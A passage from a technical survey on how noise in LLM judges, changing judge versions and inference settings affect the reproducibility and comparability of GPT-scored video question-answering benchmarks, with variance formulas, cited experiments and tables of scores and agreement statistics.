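Let $\sigma_G^2$ be the variance in accuracy caused by generating new answers, and $\sigma_J^2$ the variance caused by the judge. If a team generates $g$ answer files and has the judge mark each one $r$ times, the variance of the average is

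$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{g} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{gr}.$$

Increasing $r$ shrinks only the second term. Judging one file a hundred times would give a very precise score for that file, but wouldn't show how the video model would do if it answered the questions again. Making the video model always pick its most likely word removes most of the first term, though small numerical differences can remain.

### How much noise reaches the accuracy figure

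The noise from the judge depends on how often two runs disagree and on how many answers they cover. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the judge accepts answer $i$ on any one run. The variance of that single verdict is $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the verdicts vary independently, the variance of the accepted share over $n$ answers is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i).$$

Two runs disagree about answer $i$ if one says "yes" and the other says "no", which has probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. The expected share of changed verdicts is therefore

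$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}2p_i(1-p_i).$$

Substituting $d$ into the variance gives the standard deviation of one run's accuracy, as a fraction:

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}.$$

The table gives this in percentage points for three values of $d$.

| Test | Answers | $d$ = 3% | $d$ = 5% | $d$ = 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small sample | 100 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 8,000 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
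| MSVD-QA | about 13,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| MSRVTT-QA | about 73,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

All three values of $d$ come from text tasks, because no comparable figure exists for video answers. The lowest is based on *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), in which Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran seven model configurations five times on nine benchmarks through the models' APIs. On average, two runs agreed 96.9% of the time on whether an answer was correct. The models were answering questions, not judging other models' answers.

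The middle value is close to the flip rates of Ayyagari's main judge, and the highest is close to those in *The Coin Flip Judge?* at a temperature of 1. Flip rates don't always equal $d$. If a flip means a verdict that differs from the answer's most common one, $d$ can be up to twice the flip rate. Even then, the noise stays small on large test sets, because doubling $d$ multiplies the standard deviation by only 1.4.

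The difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/n}$, because both runs contribute noise. On ActivityNet-QA, this standard deviation is 0.25 points when $d$ is 5% and 0.40 points when $d$ is 13%.

The same formula applies to the gap between two video models if $d$ is similar for both. On MSRVTT-QA, LLaVA-Hound-SFT leads LLaMA-VID-13B by 0.22 points under the 0301 snapshot. Run-to-run variation in judging would give this gap a standard deviation of 0.08 points at $d$ = 5%, or 0.13 at 13%, so LLaVA-Hound-SFT would probably still lead if 0301 scored the same answers again. But it trails under 0613, so a ranking can be repeatable with one judge and still depend on which judge is used.

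### Noise from the choice of questions

The questions in a test set are themselves a sample, and a different sample would give a different accuracy. At 70% accuracy on 8,000 questions, the usual standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{8000}} \approx 0.0051,$$

or about 0.5 points. This already includes the judge's noise. If $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

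$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n} = \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{n} + \frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{n}.$$

The first part comes from the judge and the second from differences between questions. With $d$ = 5%, the judge accounts for only about 12% of the total, so a perfectly consistent judge would reduce the standard error from 0.51 to 0.48 points.

Ayyagari found the same imbalance on text benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top-ranked sets of models were identical in all ten runs, yet four to six of the nine pairs of adjacent models were statistically indistinguishable. Most of that uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. With the noisier Claude Sonnet judges, however, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

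The judge's random errors matter more when comparing two video models on the same questions. Hard questions lower both models' scores, so some of the question noise cancels in the gap between them, but the judge's random errors don't. If the two models receive different marks on a share $D$ of the questions and their accuracies are close, the variance of the gap is about $D/n$, of which the judge contributes $d/n$.

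If the marks differ on 20% of questions and $d$ is 5%, the judge causes a quarter of the variance. The marks for two versions of one model might differ on only 6%, and the judge would then cause five sixths of the variance. Repeated judging is therefore most useful for ablations and other small changes to a model, where the answers are nearly the same.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Averaging $k$ runs of the judge on the same answers reduces the standard deviation to $\sqrt{d/(2nk)}$. At $d$ = 5%, five runs on ActivityNet-QA would reduce it from 0.18 to 0.08 points, but the 0.48 points from the choice of questions would remain.

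The effect of the judge's version would remain too. If $\mu_v$ is the accuracy that version $v$ gives on average and $e_r$ is the random error in run $r$, the average of $k$ runs is

$$\mu_v + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{r=1}^{k}e_r.$$

More runs make the second term smaller but leave $\mu_v$ unchanged. A hundred runs with each snapshot would have measured FreeVA's ten-point drop between 0301 and 0613 more precisely without reducing it.

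A few total scores also give a poor estimate of the noise. A standard deviation calculated from five runs has a typical error of about 35%. Comparing individual verdicts gives a much better estimate from fewer runs. If two runs on 8,000 answers disagree about 400 of them, $d$ is 5%, with a standard error of only about a quarter of a point. The saved verdicts from two runs are therefore enough to estimate the judge's noise, as long as the verdicts vary independently.

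### When verdicts change together

Verdicts are not independent when something shifts many of them in the same direction. For example, a model alias might switch to another snapshot during a job, or the provider might change its hardware between runs. A script that puts several answers into one request can also link smaller groups of verdicts. Caching causes a different error, because returning stored replies on the second run makes the judge look perfectly consistent however uncertain its verdicts are.

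Even a weak link between verdicts matters on a large test set. If all verdicts are equally uncertain and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

With 8,000 answers and $d$ = 5%, a correlation of just 0.001 triples the noise from 0.18 to 0.53 points. A team can check for this correlation by comparing the spread of its total scores with the spread expected from the changed verdicts. If the totals vary much more than expected, the verdicts are probably changing together.

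*SemComp-Bench* (2026), a test for models that generate videos, may contain an example of a judge whose scores vary widely between runs. The judge marked each video three times, in calls made at different times. On one of four criteria, the Seedance 2.0 model's three scores had a standard deviation of 7.52 points, so the highest and lowest must have been at least 13 points apart. The standard deviations reported for that part of the test are all consistent with a set of 60 videos. If a coin toss decided each mark, the standard deviation for 60 videos would be about 6.5 points. Three runs are too few to rule out chance, but the scores should vary much less than that if the judge gives most videos the same mark each time.

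### What do video papers report?

Papers on GPT-scored video question answering usually report one number per model. Neither MBZUAI's results table nor Wu's snapshot comparison includes standard deviations.

Repeated judging is easier to find in work on video generation. In *SemComp-Bench*, the standard deviation of the overall outcome score is 0.96 points for Phantom-1.3B and 4.41 for Seedance 2.0, so the noise can differ greatly between models on one test. *WorldJen* (2026) had its judge rate the output of six models twice, using 50 prompts and 16 aspects of quality. No model's average rating changed significantly at the 1% level. This suggests the averages are stable, but a test that strict could miss small changes.

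*NarrLV* (2025) asks the judge each question about a generated video five times and bases the score on the share of replies that give a particular answer, so an uncertain item can receive partial credit. This seems to help because, in the paper's examples, the judge (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) gave the same reply all five times when the frames made the answer clear, but its replies varied when the question was ambiguous.

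Other papers rerun the answering system instead of the judge. *Evaluating Zero-Shot GPT-4V Performance on 3D Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (2024) reported very little variation when GPT-4V answered the same questions about 3D scenes again. *VideoJSON* (2026), which introduces a system for very long videos, reported more variation. Over five runs with identical settings, the system's standard deviations ranged from 0.75 to 2.71 points on five datasets. On one of them, Ego-R1-Bench, accuracy ranged from 76% to 84%.

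The main results in *VideoJSON* come from the first run. On the week-long part of the MM-Lifelong dataset, that run scored the highest of five, at 59.75% compared with an average of 57.90%. The paper reports both figures. With only one run, nobody would have known that the published score was almost two points above the system's average.

The number of questions doesn't reliably predict this noise. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) repeated tests in which models answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the video. The standard deviation was 0.38 points on the 4,996 questions from NExT-QA but only 0.16 on the 3,200 from Video-MME v2. The formula for $d$ implies that the models switched between right and wrong on about 14% of the NExT-QA questions and 2% of the Video-MME v2 questions. Those percentages are rough because the formula assumes independent answers and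 the standard deviations are themselves estimates.

Repeating each model's test separately does not show whether an improvement is stable. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) addresses this for systems that work through a video question in several steps. It notes that results for an earlier system, SVAgent, were reported as the mean and standard deviation of ten runs. The paper instead measures the gap between a new method and its baseline on the same questions in each run, then tests whether that gap changes between runs. Applied to a GPT-scored test, the same design would show whether a gain from preference training holds up when the judge marks both sets of answers again.

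## Does a fixed open-weight judge solve the problem?

An open-weight judge solves the version problem. A team that has stored the weights can run the same model for as long as it has suitable hardware, and no provider can withdraw the model or replace it with another under the same name. Other groups can download the same file and score their own answers with it. But stored weights don't make the judge accurate, and they don't guarantee identical verdicts, because the output also depends on how the software runs the model.

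### What has to stay the same besides the weights

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models with six programs: Hugging Face's transformers library, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, and set every model to output its most likely word at each step. Even so, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

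The table lists what a team has to fix, mostly with examples from their tests. GPQA is a set of 198 hard science questions.

| What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | One model name can cover several sizes and releases. |
| Prompt and chat template (the markers that separate system and user messages) | Ollama silently added a start marker. Removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 8.34 points. |
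| Decoding settings | Ollama penalised repeated words by default. Turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points. |
| Numerical precision | llama.cpp and Ollama add up intermediate results in 32-bit numbers, which changes the rounding compared with pure 16-bit arithmetic. |
| Inference software and version | The gap between programs reached 16.6 points. |
| Batch size and caching | Turning off prompt caching changed the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by +3.54 points in Ollama and −0.51 in llama.cpp. |
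| Hardware | On a different type of GPU, the largest gap between programs was 17.2 points. |

Hidden defaults caused the largest gaps. With Llama 3.1 8B, correcting the start marker raised the GSM8K score by 8.34 points, and correcting the repetition penalty in a separate test raised it by 1.67 points. Together, the two corrections would close the 9.93-point gap between Ollama and transformers. A team can correct such defaults once it knows about them. The remaining differences come from rounding and have no consistent direction.

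A judge will probably vary less than these models did, because it writes a short verdict instead of a long chain of reasoning. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the best and worst programs differed by only 0.4 to 1.4 points, but no model scored above 29%, which also left less room for a difference.

The same experiment shows that exact repetition is possible. When Pape and colleagues sent one request at a time, four of the six programs gave the same accuracy in all twelve runs on GSM8K, GPQA and a coding test. The other two, LMDeploy and vLLM, sometimes varied. With Qwen3 30B on vLLM, the GPQA score had a standard deviation of 1.44 points, or about three questions.

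However, outsiders often lack the information to copy a set-up. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models locally. They could confirm that 3,860 (43%) came with code and a file specifying the software environment.

### How batching changes an answer at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, a server can give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to batching, in which the server processes several requests together.

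The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, the first sum is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep different numbers of digits, but the order of additions affects their results in the same way. Batching can then change a verdict as follows:

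1. The server groups the requests that are waiting, so the batch size depends on how busy it is.
2. The GPU divides the work among its cores according to the batch size. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. In a small one, several cores may share a sum and combine their parts at the end.
3. Sharing a sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.
4. The small differences pass through the model's layers and slightly change the score of every possible next word.
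5. If "yes" and "no" are almost tied, the change can put the other word ahead.
6. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the reply can change too.

The answers vary because the user doesn't control which other requests arrive at the same time and are processed in the same batch. An identical batch would give an identical result. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this variation because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random choice of words, and there is no random choice at temperature 0.

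Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

A judge's whole reply is much shorter than 102 tokens, so most verdicts should stay the same between runs. The exceptions are answers on which the judge is undecided from the start. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that a word's probability shifts negligibly between runs when it is near 0 or 1, but significantly when it is between 0.2 and 0.8. Batching noise therefore mainly affects borderline answers, which are also the ones on which different judges tend to disagree.

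One solution is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of the lab's replies were identical. However, generating 1,000 short replies with an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *LLM-42* (2026), both vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach, but the slowdown may be why people use it mostly for debugging and verification.

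Sending requests one at a time also removes the effect of batching, but not that of caching. Many programs save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change a model's output even when every request runs alone, because the program then processes fewer tokens at once. The Video-ChatGPT protocol opens every request with the same system message, so with caching on, the judge can score the first answer in a file using different arithmetic from the rest.

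### Open-weight judges in video tests

Maaz and Rasheed, who helped create the GPT-3.5 protocol, were among the first to move away from it. *PG-Video-LLaVA* (2023), which they co-wrote, appeared five months after Video-ChatGPT and replaced GPT-3.5 with Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, for the five-aspect test because a closed judge limits reproducibility. It also rescored the competing models with Vicuna, so the comparisons within its table are fair.

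*AuroraCap* (2024) introduced VDCscore, which uses Llama 3.1 8B at every step to score detailed video descriptions. Llama first turns each reference description into short questions and answers, which stay the same for all models. It then answers those questions using only the description written by the video model. Finally, it compares the two sets of answers and gives each pair a verdict and a rating, as in the Video-ChatGPT protocol.

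The paper compared VDCscore with human preferences, expressed as Elo ratings (chess-style ratings based on pairwise comparisons), and reports that it matches them more closely than an older measure that uses ChatGPT as judge. Across the sixteen models in the main results table, the correlation with the human ratings works out at about 0.57 for VDCscore accuracy and 0.48 for the ChatGPT measure, though the ChatGPT figure covers only two of the five types of description. With sixteen models, that difference could easily be due to chance. VDCscore also ranks LLaVA-1.6-13B sixth, while the human ranking puts it last.

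VDCscore uses Llama as its judge and breaks a description into questions, while the older measure uses ChatGPT and rates the description as a whole. Because both the judge and the method differ, even if VDCscore clearly performed better, that wouldn't show that Llama is a better judge than ChatGPT.

*Wolf* (2024), another paper on video descriptions, tried both GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3.2 as judges and chose GPT-4 because Llama's results varied between runs. If random sampling caused the variation, a lower temperature would have reduced it. The paper instead used GPT-4 under the undated model name gpt-4, so OpenAI controlled which version did the judging.

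More recent tests, such as *CineMME*, have used larger open-weight judges and checked them against human raters. On *MMBench-Video*, Qwen2-72B agreed with humans far better than GPT-3.5 did, so an open-weight judge isn't necessarily weaker, at least when it has a reference answer.

### Judges that watch the video

A judge that receives the video frames could check the extra details that a text-only judge can't. Several open-weight models accept video, but early results with such judges were poor.

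In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had five models that can see the video rate other models' answers from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with those from a debate between GPT-3.5 and a text-only GPT-4o, which had reference answers but no video. Video-LLaVA, one of the five judges, gave almost every candidate model an average close to 4. One of those models, LLaMA-VID, scored below 2 in every question category in the debate.

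Video-LLaVA's agreement with the debate was between −0.02 and 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o with video reached 0.60 in its best category. That figure is probably too high because GPT-4o was also one of the debaters, and the study has no human ratings to check it against. Either way, Video-LLaVA can't separate good answers from bad ones, because it gives nearly all of them a 4.

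Combining judges didn't help either. When GPT-4o saw the weaker models' reviews before giving its own rating, its agreement with the debate fell. Liu and Zhang also fine-tuned Video-LLaVA to understand videos better, but its ratings stayed high and its agreement improved only slightly.

In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to judge. Their method starts with a video, an instruction and a good answer, which counts as a 5. One model writes worse answers meant to deserve a 4, 3, 2 or 1, and a second model rates them. If the rating doesn't match the intended one, the first model revises the answer using the second model's comments. The team used the resulting 103,825 rated answers to fine-tune versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

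The next table shows how often judges picked the same answer as people. The first column uses VideoAutoArena, an existing set of human preferences. The second uses pairs of answers on which two annotators agreed, generated by the team's own method with intended scores of 2 and 3. Each judge ran in two set-ups, and the table gives the better result.

| Judge | VideoAutoArena | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
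| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.29% | 89.03% |
| VideoJudge-7B | 87.45% | 93.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90.59% | 92.83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.80% | 94.51% |

Training clearly improved the 7-billion-parameter model and brought it close to one ten times its size. On the hard pairs, the scores of VideoJudge-7B and the largest model differ by about two pairs. The paper claims that VideoJudge-7B beats the larger models on three of four benchmarks, but this depends on the measure. On the benchmark built from LLaVA-Video data, for example, its average error is smaller than the 72-billion-parameter model's (0.52 against 0.61), but its correlation with the intended ratings is slightly lower. VideoJudge also has an advantage on that benchmark because its training data came from the same process.

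Waheed and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to see the video, because text-only Qwen3 models did worse. But those models received a machine-written description of the video instead of a reference answer, so the comparison doesn't show that a text-only judge is worse on tests such as MSVD-QA, where the judge receives the correct answer.

A judge that takes video as input adds another setting that papers need to report, the number of frames. VideoJudge's agreement with the intended ratings improved with more frames, up to about 120. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the correlation for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.56 to 0.42, while the trained version remained stable.

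### Newer tests of video judges

A judge can recognise the events in a video and still miss a mistake in their order. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of claims that describe the same events in opposite orders. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 64% of the time when asked which event came first. When it judged each claim on its own, its scores distinguished true claims from reordered ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. It could tell correct events from incorrect ones more than 90% of the time in both formats.

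This matters for GPT-style scoring because a judge normally marks one answer at a time. The difficulty arises partly because the model's scores are generally higher for some videos than for others, so a false claim about one video can score higher than a true claim about another.

Their remedy, TemporalJudge, trains on comparisons within a single video. The model describes three segments whose order is known, and software joins the descriptions into one true claim and three false ones, each with two events swapped. Training raises the true claim's score relative to the others. Choi and colleagues measured the result with AUC, the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, so random guessing would score 50.

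| Judge | Wrong order | Wrong events |
|---|---|---|
| VideoJudge-7B | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with TemporalJudge training | 79.0 | 92.4 |

These are averages over three test sets, on which Qwen3-VL-8B does better than in the first experiment. TemporalJudge also improved two other video models, but brought little or no consistent improvement in judging how long events lasted or how often they happened.

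VideoJudge-7B did surprisingly poorly given its agreement with people in the earlier tests, partly because it gives only whole-number ratings, so many true and false claims tie. With a method that extracts finer scores from the same model, its AUC rose to 66.3 for wrong events but reached only 52.7 for wrong order. VideoJudge was trained to rate whole answers to instructions, and that training doesn't seem to carry over well to short claims.

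Open-weight judges did no better on very long videos. For *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) built 630 pairs of answers about video collections of roughly 100 hours each. The judges saw 128 frames, chosen by a search system, along with the sound or a transcript. People agreed with the intended choice on 93.0% of a sample. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best judge, scored 75.4%, while VideoJudge-7B scored 47.8% and the open-weight models they ran on their own GPUs scored between 44% and 60%.

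The selection of pairs may exaggerate the gap between small and large judges. Islam and Song kept only pairs that at least one of two small open-weight models got wrong, and similar models probably struggle with the same pairs. Finding the evidence was also a large part of the task, a problem that a judge of ten-second clips doesn't face. In 61 of 100 errors they examined, the search system hadn't retrieved the relevant moment.

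For the older question-answering sets, there is currently better evidence for using a large text-only judge with reference answers than a small judge that watches the video. Video judges are more promising for checking invented details, where a one-word reference answer is little help, but their results vary too much from test to test to assume they will work on a new one.

### Favouritism, cost and older scores

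An open-weight judge might favour answers from its own model family, and many open video models are built on Llama, Qwen or Vicuna. *PG-Video-LLaVA*, for example, used Vicuna to judge its own model and Video-ChatGPT, both of which wrote their answers with versions of Vicuna. A GPT judge has the same weakness when it marks answers from another OpenAI model.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that judges strongly favour their own output. In *AuroraCap*, Llama 3.1 8B and Vicuna wrote descriptions without seeing the videos, as a baseline. The Llama judge scored its own descriptions between 17.8% and 20.1%, depending on the type, and Vicuna's between 21.7% and 23.1%. However, VDCscore leaves little room for a preference in writing style, because the judge first rewrites each description as short answers. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Qwen3-VL also scored a rival's answers above its own.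 Two cases can't rule out favouritism, but a team can test for it by having a judge from another model family score the same saved answers.

An open-weight judge can run on modest hardware. In 16-bit precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so an 8-billion-parameter judge needs about 16 GB for its weights and fits on one GPU. Thinking Machines Lab's slower, repeatable method took 42 seconds per 1,000 replies. At that rate, marking ActivityNet-QA would take about six minutes and MSRVTT-QA about 50. These estimates are rough because judging prompts and replies differ in length from those in the lab's test.

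The judges that agree best with people are much larger. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 144 GB of memory, so it has to be split across at least two 80 GB GPUs. Quantization shrinks the model by storing its weights in fewer bits, but this also changes the judge. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that quantization increases the differences that caching causes. A quantized copy therefore counts as a separate judge, and its scores may not match the original's.

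Scores from an open-weight judge also can't be compared directly with those published since 2023, but neither can scores from a current OpenAI model. Such comparisons were already unreliable because, as Wu showed, the older scores come from several GPT-3.5 snapshots.

If an older model's weights are public, a team can rerun the model, as Zhang and colleagues did, and score its answers with the new judge. This takes more work than copying numbers from a table, and even *AuroraCap*, which used an open-weight judge for its own benchmark, listed its ActivityNet-QA result beside Video-ChatGPT's original 35.2%. If neither the weights nor the saved answers are available, no new judge can put the old score on the same scale.

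## How can video results be made comparable?

The most reliable way to compare two video models is to have the same judge score saved answers from both. Reporting which judge was used helps less, because it reveals a mismatch but doesn't remove it. A second judge or a set of human scores can then test whether the first judge's scores are accurate. Some older scores will never be comparable with new ones, because GPT-3.5, which produced them, is no longer available.

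### Naming the judge

Zhang et al. and Wu both asked authors in 2024 to name the judge snapshot, which takes one line of text. Readers can then tell which scores are already comparable, and sometimes the likely direction of an error, but naming the snapshot doesn't make other scores comparable.

In their main results table, Zhang and colleagues copied the scores of six of the twelve older models from other papers and marked them with an asterisk. One of the six, VLM-RLAIF, trails LLaVA-Hound-DPO by 4.3 points on MSVD-QA and 7.2 on MSRVTT-QA. The judge for LLaVA-Hound-DPO was the 0613 snapshot, which was the strictest on both test sets in their experiment and in Wu's. If a different snapshot judged VLM-RLAIF, its scores are probably too high and LLaVA-Hound-DPO's real lead is probably larger.

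A paper needs to report a current judge's reasoning setting and scoring date as well as its name. Many judges let the user choose how much reasoning the model does before it replies, and *LF-VideoQA* ran GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort but GPT-5.6 Terra at low. The scoring date is especially important if the team called an alias. OpenAI's API can also supply a model's shutdown date, so before a project starts, a script can check how long the judge will remain available.

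### Scoring the baselines again

A team can remove the version shift from a comparison by marking its own model and every baseline with the same judge version. The marking is cheap. In *LF-VideoQA*, marking 6,600 long answers cost $8 with GPT-5.6 Terra and $5 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, marking one video model's answers would cost $6 to $10 on ActivityNet-QA and $55 to $90 on MSRVTT-QA. The actual cost would probably be lower because the answers on these benchmarks are shorter.

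A judge that watches the video costs more. In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark explanations of jokes and satire in 1,000 social media videos. Marking each video model's explanations cost about $2.65 at list prices, 3.5 times as much per answer as the same judge cost in *LF-VideoQA*. The actual bill was about a quarter higher.

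Running the old models is the harder part because it requires GPUs, working code and the videos. *LF-VideoQA*, which has questions about 94 films, provides scripts for downloading the screenplays and subtitles, but users have to obtain the films themselves.

Wu avoided most of these reruns by comparing each older score with FreeVA's score under the same judge snapshot, but this method no longer works for GPT-3.5.

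### Can an old score be converted?

If a new judge always added the same number of points, a team could convert old scores without re-marking any answers. The LLaVA-Hound experiment can test this. The table gives each model's average accuracy over MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA with the 0613 snapshot as judge, and the change in points when another snapshot marks the same answers.

| Video model | Accuracy under 0613 | Change under 0301 | Change under 1106 |
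|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 56.39% | +12.00 | +2.08 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 58.43% | +10.44 | +2.53 |
| Video-LLaVA | 59.70% | +11.32 | +3.19 |
| LLaMA-VID-7B | 60.19% | +10.98 | +2.91 |
| LLaMA-VID-13B | 61.65% | +10.71 | +2.57 |
| Mean of these five | 59.27% | +11.09 | +2.66 |
| LLaVA-Hound-SFT | 62.65% | +12.18 | +5.11 |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | 70.75% | +11.28 | +6.86 |

A team that knew how much the five outside models' scores changed between judge versions could use the mean change to convert the two LLaVA-Hound scores. This works fairly well from 0613 to 0301. It predicts 81.84% for the DPO model, which scored 82.03%, and its prediction for the SFT model is 1.1 points too low.

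The same method fails when converting scores from 0613 to 1106. It predicts 73.41% for the DPO model, 4.2 points below the actual 77.61%, and puts the SFT model 2.5 points too low. Because it adds the same amount to both scores, it also leaves the gain from DPO at 8.1 points, while the actual gain under 1106 was almost 10.

Even the good result for 0301 is partly luck, because the errors on individual test sets nearly cancel in the average. With a separate offset for each test set, the prediction for the DPO model is 2.2 points too high on MSVD-QA, 1.6 too high on MSRVTT-QA and 4.4 too low on TGIF-QA.

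Converting scores with a straight line instead of a fixed offset gives mixed results. Old and new accuracies would lie exactly on a line if each judge accepted the same share of right answers, and the same share of wrong ones, from every video model. Fitting a line to the five outside models cuts the error in the DPO model's predicted score under 1106 from 4.2 points to 2.7, but raises it under 0301 from 0.2 to 2.4. Five models scoring between 56% and 62% are too few, and too close together, to predict the score of one at 71%.

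An offset can roughly estimate an old model's score if the model resembles those used to calculate the offset. It is least reliable for a model trained in a new way, which is often the one researchers want to compare. After conversion, a gap of four or five points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

### Publishing the answers

If a team publishes its video model's answers, anyone can score them again without the videos, the model or a GPU to run it. If each question, with its reference answer and the model's reply, takes about 200 characters, all of MSRVTT-QA would fit in a file of roughly 15 MB.

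Published answers also help explain why a score has changed. If Video-ChatGPT is rerun and its new score differs from the 2023 one, the cause could be the judge or a change in the answers. Rescoring the original answers rules out the second cause. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their captions, model weights and code, but their list doesn't include the answers.

Teams should also release the judge's raw replies, so that readers can check how the script handled malformed ones and see which verdicts changed under a new judge. Teams should keep their own copies, because a provider can withdraw its evaluation tools as well as its models. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for running graded tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026.

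With every gpt-3.5-turbo snapshot gone, along with any fine-tuned versions, what a team can recover from an old result depends on what someone saved.

| What survives | What a team can still do |
|---|---|
| The answers and the old judge's replies | Recalculate the old score, mark the answers with a new judge, and compare the two judges answer by answer |
| The answers only | Mark them with a new judge |
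| The model's weights and code | Generate new answers and mark those, though they may differ from the originals |
| The published score only | Estimate a rough offset, or leave the model out of the comparison |

The first row is the most useful because it preserves the decisions of a judge that nobody can run anymore. A team with a file of 0613 verdicts from 2023 could have a current judge mark the same answers and see where the two disagree. But the team still couldn't learn how 0613 would have marked a new model's answers.

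### Marking with several judges

Scoring the same answers with a second judge shows whether a result depends on the choice of judge. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini to rate the same free-text answers from 0 to 100, and counted answers rated at least 80 as correct. Some answers came from Gemini 3.6 Flash answering directly, and others came from agents, which search a video in several steps. The table gives three pairs whose order depends on the judge.

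| Test set | System | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Judge: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.2% | 54.0% |
| NExT-QA | Gaia agent | 55.5% | 55.2% |
| EgoSchema | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| EgoSchema | DVD agent | 25.4% | 25.6% |
| Perception Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Perception Test | Gaia agent | 64.1% | 70.9% |

The NExT-QA reversal is the most convincing because the gap moves by almost nine points on a test with 4,996 questions, while the other two tests have about 500 each. GPT-5.4 mini also gives lower scores than the other judge on NExT-QA and higher scores on EgoSchema, so a single offset would not correct the difference between these judges either.

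Changing the judge moved accuracy by up to 11.9 points. Repeated runs with the same judge would not have revealed this. 77 of the paper's results were scored three times each, and the standard deviation was never above 0.65 points.

Wang and colleagues found a more specific problem with their second judge, the open-weight Qwen3-Omni-30B. That judge and Gemini 3.8 Flash each scored 9,000 explanations from eight video models and a human baseline. Both ranked the human baseline first and the two versions of Qwen3-Omni next. But Gemini ranked MiniCPM-o-2.6 last, with 0.74 points out of 12, while Qwen3-Omni-30B ranked it fourth, with 8.16.

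MiniCPM's answers averaged 321 words, while every other system's averaged between 24 and 70. Across all the explanations, longer ones tended to score slightly higher with the open-weight judge and lower with Gemini. With MiniCPM excluded, only one other model changes rank relative to the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the open-weight judge can replace Gemini when answers are of ordinary length, but comparisons of its scores with human marks give reason for caution.

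### What does kappa measure?

Two judges can agree often simply because most answers deserve the same mark. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each mark.

Wang and colleagues' human check shows why correcting agreement for chance matters. An annotator compared 200 pairs of explanations and called both poor in 138 of them, so a judge that always answered "both poor" would agree with the annotator 69% of the time. Gemini agreed 68% of the time, but its kappa was 0.41, while the kappa of the judge that always gave the same answer would be 0 because all of its agreement is expected by chance. Qwen3-Omni agreed on 41% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.13, mainly because it accepted explanations that the annotator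 had rejected.

*LF-VideoQA*, from November 2026, is a good example of checking judges against one another. Its three judges labelled 27,875 claims from the answers that 33 set-ups gave to the same 200 questions.

| Judges | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.778 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.732 |
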